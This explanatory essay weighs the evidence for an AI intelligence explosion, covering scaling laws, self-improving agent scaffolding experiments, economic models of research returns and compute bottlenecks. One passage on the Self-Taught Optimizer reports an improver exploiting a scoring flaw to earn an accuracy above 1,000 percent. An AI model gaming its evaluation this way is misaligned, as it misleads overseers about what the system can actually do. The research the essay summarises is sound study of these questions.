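Language models have a learning curve of their own, which researchers call a scaling law. It relates the computing power used in training to the model's error, meaning how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error fell as a power of the computing power:

reducible error ∝ compute^(−a)

The reducible error is the part a better model could remove. Some error always remains, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next.

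With an exponent *a* of 0.05, close to the 2020 estimate, doubling the computing power cuts the reducible error by only about 3.4 percent. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power (2 to the power 20), and halving it again takes another factor of a million. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each halving takes about six years.

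The computing power needed to halve the error depends heavily on the exponent. Kaplan's team did not separate out the error that no model can remove. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did so in 2022, and their figures imply an exponent of about 0.15. Halving the remaining error then takes roughly 90 times the computing power, or two years' growth at the same pace. Both versions of the law have steeply diminishing returns, and any acceleration would have to come from outside the law, for example from AI systems that found ways to make training more efficient.

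A small fall in error can still bring a large gain in ability. The error is an average over all the text, and most words are easy to predict. A model that gets slightly better on average may have become much better at predicting the few words that matter, such as those in the decisive step of a proof.

Small gains in accuracy also add up over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps finishes the task 37 percent of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.5 percent raises that to 61 percent, and cutting it to 0.1 percent raises it to 90 percent. Halving the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent also doubles the length of the tasks that the agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which further raises their chance of finishing.

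This arithmetic helps explain how METR's measure of task length has doubled every three or four months since 2024 while returns to computing power diminish. But companies now also train models by trial and error on practice tasks with checkable answers, much as AlphaZero learned from games, and the 2020 law, which concerns text prediction, does not describe that stage.

### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolding

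A trained model can also get better results without further training if someone improves its scaffolding (or harness), the code that prompts the model, gives it tools and selects which answers to keep. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program called an improver, which prompted GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code and kept the version that scored highest. They then ran the improver on its own code.

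Each improver's score measured the quality of the programs it produced. Those programs had to find a hidden rule in strings of ones and zeros, even though some of the examples were mislabeled. The original improver scored 61 percent, and the average score across five runs rose over the next three rounds. An improver from the fourth round of one run also beat the original on five unfamiliar tasks, though by very different margins. It scored 75 percent on a standard logic problem, compared with the original's 21 percent, but only 22.1 percent on an assignment problem, compared with 20.6 percent.

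Three or four rounds are too few to tell whether the gains were growing, and individual runs sometimes got worse. Tests with weaker models were more useful. With GPT-3.5, the improver started slightly higher, at 65 percent, but the average then fell, and only 12 percent of runs gained at least 3 percent. A bad edit damages the program that makes the next edit. Whether this system improved or got worse therefore depended on how good the model was at improving code, and a higher starting score did not help.

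The loop also exploited mistakes in the scoring. In one early version, an improver returned its answers in an unexpected format and received an accuracy score of over 1,000 percent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for much longer. It tests each change, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent built on a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round an agent studied the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and edited its own code. The new version took a coding test and joined an archive if it could still edit code. Later rounds could start from any agent in the archive, including weak ones, because a change that lowers the score sometimes makes a later improvement possible.

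After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of its tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 percent at the start. The odds of success therefore doubled twice, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. For instance, the agents added a way to view part of a file instead of all of it, and made several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

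Zhang and colleagues then repeated the SWE-bench experiment with the original agent making all the edits. That version improved in the early rounds, then tapered off and ended at 39 percent. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at improving agents, which a runaway requires and most experiments don't test. Without the archive, the system reached only 23 percent.

The link looks rather weak, though. It was worth 11 percentage points after 80 rounds. The full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the comparison run. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent people had built for the same model. Zhang and colleagues report continued progress, which is a weaker claim than acceleration, and they leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

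Some of the gains were also specific to a particular model and test. When Zhang and colleagues moved the agent from the Polyglot run to two Claude models, it added only about one point to each model's score. The agent from the SWE-bench run transferred better, raising the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 percent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that chose which agents to keep and modify. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on it by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes in one program, so the program can also revise how it improves itself. This is closer to recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

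### AlphaEvolve and a loop worth 1 percent

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves other programs instead of its own scaffolding. Its two main parts, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), are a language model that alters some of the best programs found so far and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, that scores the new versions. The cycle then repeats with the better ones.

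AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where the best known general method had needed 49 since 1969. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and beat it for 14. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and improved on it 20 percent.

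AlphaEvolve also helped to train the Gemini models that it runs on, which is the kind of loop the runaway argument describes. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, but this shortened the training by only 1 percent. The calculation must have taken roughly a twentieth of the total time, so even doing it instantly would have saved only about 5 percent. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1 percent. Another program AlphaEvolve wrote recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power by scheduling work better.

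These are one-off gains, so they cannot show whether a second round would be worth more than the first. They are also a clear case of the bottleneck problem. But Google DeepMind reports that this kind of optimisation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, which frees the engineers for other work.

People still had to define success for AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions. The evaluator is easy to write when the goal is fewer multiplications, but much harder to write when experts learn what they want only by looking at bad answers.

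### Automated researchers in 2026

The newest experiments apply the loop to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another. The second agent has a fixed budget for research tasks such as training a model to a target or finding a faster algorithm. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best previous version on data that the agent cannot see.

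In eight days it produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's own engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Grades on the tasks used for selection can flatter the winner, so Srikanth and colleagues also ran four outside tests:

| Outside test | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Agent built by people |
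|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The improvement carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which had no counterpart in the selection tasks. But most of the gain came in the first half of the run. After step 47, only results on the algorithm contests clearly improved further.

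Any search, even a blind one, should slow somewhat because records get harder to break. If the starting agent and the 99 rewrites had differed in quality only by chance, about four of the rewrites would still have set a new record, mostly early on. The main run had seven, and two further runs had four and two. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of compounding. The two late successes in the main run count slightly in favour of compounding, since a blind search would average fewer than one in the second half.

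In the main run, the agent built by people proposed every rewrite, much like the fixed editor in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Srikanth and colleagues recognised that acceleration requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and tested this in what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting for three runs of 50 steps, and ran the agent built by people three times from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean that it worked faster, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. More runs would have been too expensive.

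*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also allowed training. It gave five leading AI models 24 hours and four graphics processors each to improve a small, separate model by changing its scaffolding, its training or both. The best of the five, GPT-6 Astra, raised the small model's average score on five tests from 1 to 31 percent, while the weakest raised it to only 8 percent. A professionally trained version of the same small model, with good scaffolding, scored 37 percent.

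In runs that improved on the starting system, the first version the researcher submitted for scoring typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain. It brought the largest single improvement in 25 of the 28 runs that Xiao and colleagues examined. In the longer runs, later versions set new records less than half as often in the second half of the run as in the first.

The starting point exaggerates this pattern. A system that scores 1 percent often cannot give its answers in the right format, and fixing that produces a large, one-time gain. The one-day limit also leaves little time for slow, ambitious ideas. Still, Xiao and colleagues found a reason for the slowdown that might apply more widely: changing either the model or its scaffolding alters the value of the other. Models that a researcher had trained with one set of scaffolding averaged 19.8 percent with it, but only 2.6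 percent with scaffolding that suited the professionally trained model very well. Each improvement to the scaffolding could therefore erase the gains from the previous round of training.

The stronger researchers coped better because they changed their plans in response to results. On the coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra found that its training made the small model worse, so it submitted the untrained version every time. Qwen3.8-max, one of the weaker researchers, tended to attribute poor results to a lack of data and train again.

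### When the model changes too

Better scaffolding mostly helps a model use the ability it already has, so a loop that improves only the scaffolding should eventually run out of improvements. How soon that happens varies. On the algorithm contests, AIDE²'s final scaffolding raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, above what the far stronger Claude Fable 5 achieved with the original scaffolding. On the machine-learning contests, the same scaffolding made no clear difference to Fable 5. On this evidence, scaffolding alone seems unlikely to produce years of progress, and even less likely to produce an intelligence explosion.

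Retraining the model could move the limit. The strongest hint comes from the Self-Taught Optimizer, where performance fell over repeated rounds of the loop with GPT-3.5 but rose in the same loop with GPT-4. Changing the model reversed the trend, which GPT-3.5's own edits had not done. If a future system could train a successor as far ahead of it as GPT-4 was of GPT-3.5, the successor might find improvements that its predecessor had missed. The 2026 results, in which most of the gains came early, would then be a poor guide to later progress.

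None of these experiments tested that. AlphaZero retrained its own network but could not change its design or its goal. In CoEvoBench the small model improved, but it never took over as the researcher, so research quality stayed fixed.

Retraining also makes each round longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds in about two weeks, but at three months per training run, the same number would take 20 years. Companies can save much of that time by trying most ideas on small models first. But they cannot afford to train and discard dozens of full-size models to find a better one, so each new generation has to bring a far larger gain than a typical edit to an agent's code.

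## Whether better AI can outpace the growing difficulty of research

Better AI adds to the workforce that looks for further improvements, but each discovery leaves harder problems to solve. A runaway requires the workforce to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Most attempts to compare the two use one small model from economics, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which numbers to put into it.

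### How the model works

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. It relates the speed of progress to research effort and to how much researchers have already discovered. For AI, the usual measure of these discoveries is algorithmic efficiency, A. If today's methods have an A of 1, methods that reach the same ability with half the computing power have an A of 2. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

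With E for research effort, the model is

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so λ should be below 1. At 0.6, doubling their number makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

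The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the problems get harder. If β were 0, past discoveries would not affect the difficulty of new ones, and the same team could improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β were 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would cut the team's rate of improvement to 71 percent of what it was.

Most papers multiply both sides by A, which gives the amount of efficiency gained per year instead of the percentage:

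dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. If efficiency still grows at a steady rate, as it roughly has in AI, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. This happens when efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For chips, about 21 doublings in the number of transistors took about four doublings of research effort, so r was about 5.

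Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. As Chan and colleagues assume, and as in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, doubling efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, so effort is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E, and adjusting the constant, gives

dA/dt = c × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

In this equation, gains in efficiency increase the research workforce without any hiring. The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

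Papers define r differently. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Under both definitions, growth accelerates when r is above 1, but the values differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. From here on, r means the ratio.

### Two worked cases

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes one year. That doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, who would then make progress 1.52 times as fast if the problems stayed equally hard. If β is 0.5, the problems become 1.41 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 7 percent and the next doubling takes 0.93 years. If β is 0.8, the problems become 1.74 times as hard, and the next doubling takes 1.15 years.

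The same factor applies to every later doubling:

| Case | r | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 11 months | 6 months | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| λ = β | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 | 0.75 | 14 months | 4 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In the first case, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 15 years. In the last case it keeps growing forever, but ever more slowly.

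Passing the threshold does not by itself cause a sudden jump. After two years, efficiency has grown 4.2-fold when r is 1.2 and 3.7-fold when r is 0.75. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much too rough to show that difference. An industry could fully automate its research, cross the threshold and see nothing unusual for several years. It could also fall short of the threshold and still see efficiency grow sixteenfold in about four years.

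### What past research suggests about r

Most of the recent literature relies on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort in each field by counting published papers, compared it with existing estimates of how quickly the field's software had become more efficient, and calculated the values of r that best explain both.

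Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. To keep up the pace after each doubling of efficiency, researchers need 78 percent more effort at 1.2 and 44 percent more at 1.9. Both figures are far higher than the roughly 14 percent for chips, but a fully automated workforce would supply 100 percent more effort after each doubling, which is more than enough. The earlier comparison by Eth and Davidson supports the same conclusion.

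These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill give a 90 percent chance that the value for language models lies between about 1.1 and 3.2. Their ranges for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both include values at which progress would fizzle out.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the central estimates and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

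The worked case with an r of 1.2 takes more than 13 years to speed up tenfold. Part of the difference comes from the starting pace. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead of a year, which alone would cut 13 years to five. The rest comes from the gap between the two exponents. Progress accelerates only if the ratio of λ to β is high enough, but the rate of acceleration depends on λ minus β, which is 0.1 in the worked case. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a gap of 0.39. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and the pace rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings instead of 33.

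A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated work and also made one another more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe exponents above 1 as unrealistic. They had only one average rate of software progress for each field, too little to estimate λ and β separately, and they hope that their ratio is more reliable. The year-and-a-half figure therefore depends on the part of the estimate that the data support least.

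With the same ratio, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the year and a half to almost two years, and lowering λ to 0.6 lengthens it to about three. Even three years would be a dramatic acceleration by ordinary standards.

Chan and colleagues may also have underestimated the initial pace of progress. They assume that the first doubling after full automation would take as long as a doubling does today, even though the company would suddenly have far more researchers. If efficiency were doubling every month or two by then, as Eth and Davidson suggest, Chan and colleagues' exponents imply that a further tenfold acceleration would take four to eight months.

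### Reasons to distrust the estimates

The estimates come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, and its contribution is hard to separate from that of new ideas. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. Some of the progress credited to better methods may therefore have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower for a company whose chip supply stayed the same.

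Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better scaffolding, so they probably undercount progress. Counting papers also misses work from neighbouring fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network and were largely inspired by work in computer vision. Whether such omissions bias r depends on how quickly effort grew in the omitted fields.

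The existing estimates of r also use the efficiency of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained one. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

Even a perfect estimate would describe growth in the number of AIs more than growth in their intelligence. Ord points out that the model describes an efficiency explosion, in which a company can run more and more copies of an AI that is already as good as a human researcher. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would strengthen or weaken the case for an explosion. Greater intelligence could be worth far more than more copies, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make the returns to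 research look worse.

The model also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run. Ramez Naam, who expects diminishing returns to win, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents working in parallel mainly solve problems faster, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In the model, this would lower λ as the workforce grew. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.4 while β stayed at 0.5, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

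The objection is serious because full automation would multiply the workforce far faster than any company has ever hired people. But today's groups of agents may be a poor guide to how well future groups could divide up a research programme. Naam says there is less experimental evidence than he would like.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight, which is roughly their estimate of its share of research spending. With that weighting, total research input grew slightly more than threefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. That puts r at about 0.96, just under the threshold.

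The second measure leads to a bigger problem because it counts computing power for experiments as part of research effort, and a company cannot get more computing power simply by running more AI researchers. In the simplest version of the model with both inputs, holding computing power for experiments fixed cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, so even the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. Whether this version is right depends on how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

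### How strong the loop is now

All of this concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop that exists today, with people still in it, is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition follows a small improvement once round the loop:

return to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

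Each of the three numbers is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Their product is the further percentage gain in efficiency that results from an initial gain of 1 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Judging from past models, raising the score by one point takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency or 15 percent more computing power for training. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means 15 percent more efficiency takes 15 percent more research effort, so the loop sustains itself if one extra index point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

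There is little evidence on whether it does. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Later, in a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, so the true figure should be lower.

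They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the comparison between 9 and 15 percent depends on uncertain estimates. If the return to research were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the loop would already pass it on the engineers' figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold further. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency has not sped up to match, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

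The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the value of each point. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If an extra index point was worth nothing to research at the start of the period and its value then rose steadily, the last point would have to be worth about 17 percent to reach a fourfold gain by the end. That is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim this has happened, but they expect the value of a point to be rising.

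In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might not last, find none of the evidence overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but don't yet have the numbers to test it. The loop could drive acceleration even if research alone could not. It would be slower, though, because companies have to sell the AI and build the data centres.

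### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

By Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noahpinion, estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong. Naam builds on the same model, so the difference must come from the inputs.

The most doubtful number is the fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their gain from AI at between 1.4-fold and twofold. Even a fourfold gain in people's productivity would raise total research effort by only about 60 percent if people account for a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI.

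The table applies both corrections to Cunningham and colleagues' formula, leaving the 16 index points and the other values unchanged. It shows how many times stronger the loop would have to become to sustain itself.

| Gain in people's productivity | If the gain applies to all research input | If it applies to a third of research input |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Twofold | 3.6 | 10.7 |
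| 1.4-fold | 7.3 | 22 |

Corrections of this kind are enough to widen the gap from about two to between five and ten. A sceptic can therefore reach Naam's conclusion using the same theory of research and a lower estimate of how much AI helps. Both corrections are reasonable, because people overrate how much time AI saves them, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that research output rises less than researchers' productivity. Naam's range therefore seems to describe the past two years better than a gap of about two.

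The gap may not stay this large. Naam cites OpenAI's data to show how weak the loop is, but newer figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show rapid improvement. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Greater success on tasks does not necessarily make a research programme faster, but such a change within seven months makes an average over the past two years a poor guide to the present. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

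The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They also fit an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

In the model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, even in the case where efficiency becomes infinite. One would also expect costs to rise on an index where each extra point takes 15 percent more efficiency or computing power. Garicano and Imas's finding counts against a runaway only if difficulty rises faster than AI can add research effort, and rising costs alone do not show that.

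### Why full automation could change the answer

The same model can support both the claim that the loop is too weak today and the claim that it would be explosive after full automation. The two cases differ in how much additional research effort a company gets when its AI improves.

Suppose AI supplies 30 percent of research effort and people supply the rest. In a simple version of the model, doubling the AI's efficiency raises total effort by only about 23 percent, because the number of people has not changed. With an r of 1.2, maintaining the pace of research takes 78 percent more effort after each doubling, so progress slows unless the company hires more people. Once AI supplies all the effort, doubling its efficiency doubles total effort, and progress accelerates.

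The turning point comes when AI's share of research effort reaches 1 divided by r, which is about 83 percent for an r of 1.2 and about 53 percent for an r of 1.9. If r is below 1, no share is large enough. If r is above 1, AI can reach the turning point while humans still do some of the research. A feedback loop that has been weak for years could pass that point within a few AI generations if AI's share rises quickly.

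AI's share of the code can overstate its share of research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But if writing code was never the slowest part of the work, AI contributes much less than 80 percent of the research effort. By August, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

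A loop that passed the threshold could also drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training while other parts hardly change. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, AI can make that software at most twice as fast. Progress then depends on the parts that AI has not learned to improve.

The largest remaining difference is over computing power. Chan and colleagues discuss its limits separately but leave them out of the calculation that gives a tenfold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison that includes computing power. In their model, how much an extra index point helps research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. They cite older estimates which imply that one more point helps about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies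 of the AI.

If the entire budget went to running AI researchers, each extra point would raise research effort by 15 to 30 percent, which is at or above the threshold. AI could instead replace every human researcher but get only the third of the budget that now pays for them, with the rest still going to experiments. Each extra point would then raise research effort by only 5 to 10 percent, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself.

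## Whether compute, data or human work would hold the loop back

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and the experiments no faster, the project takes 55 days, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 50 days of experiments. A feedback loop can stall in the same way. Each generation of AI may write code faster than the last, but once coding takes hardly any time, further gains barely shorten the project.

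How much a scarce input limits output depends on whether other inputs can replace it. Two inputs are complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, like left and right shoes. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, like butter and margarine. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

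Even if computing power limits how fast software can progress, the limit can be high. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from Forethought, the research group where Tom Davidson works, considers a case of mild complementarity in which σ is about 0.83. With computing power fixed, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula, a thousand times as many researchers would make it about ten times as fast. Such a bottleneck would prevent infinite growth but still allow ten years' worth of progress in a single year.

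### Computing power for experiments

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period. Companies should therefore have bought far more of it per employee if it can easily replace researchers, and only a little more if it can't.

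The ratio rose steeply, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate the two are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas did not become harder to find too quickly.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to a company's largest models, instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as would be expected if they needed the experiments. This version gives a σ of about zero, which means extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

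The two answers differ because they make different assumptions about whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If researchers can keep experimenting at that level, they can now run twice as many experiments. But if the company uses the method to train a better model, and useful experiments have to grow with it, each experiment takes up as large a share of the chips as before, so researchers can't run any more of them.

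Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the amount used for training. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90 percent of research and development computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Calculating the price of computing power another way lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

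### What experiments have added

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers have already learned most of what they can on this question from existing data. They suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and comparing how much each team discovers. They also want tests of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They warn that experiments have limits, because testing a method at the largest scale takes as much computing power as the largest training runs.

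AI agents make the budget experiment cheaper because they can replace the human teams. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that deducts every training run and evaluation from an AI researcher's budget, so experimenters can vary the budget alone. One early comparison found no benefit from better hardware. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved the coding agent Codex to much more powerful chips, and the average score an automated reviewer gave its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent's weakness was in designing experiments, so computing power may become a tighter limit as agents get better at research.

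The evidence on scale is a bigger problem for anyone who expects an explosion on fixed hardware. An earlier study estimated that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for the improvements they could not test still brought the total to less than 100 times.

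Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, it needed 8 times less computing power than the older design to reach modest performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the amounts of computing power used in 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold. A company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore be unable to tell from small experiments which ideas are valuable, and might lack the computing power to benefit from the ones it found. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise found that the improvements which help most at scale take the most computing power to find and confirm.

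Forethought, which expects AI progress to accelerate, concedes that an explosion could be blocked if computing power for training stopped growing. It suggests that algorithms might then improve only half as fast, which would halve r, the returns to research effort. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

But past methods may depend on scale because companies were looking for methods that suited ever larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with fixed hardware would have reason to look for different methods. The 350-fold figure is also a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Gundlach and colleagues warn that better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

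Better tuning may also offer a way around the shortage. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small models have seemed unreliable for predicting how larger ones will perform because researchers rarely find the best training settings for them. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no regular relationship between size and performance. With 256 combinations, they could use models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict accurately the performance of models several times larger. The search is practical because a single training run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

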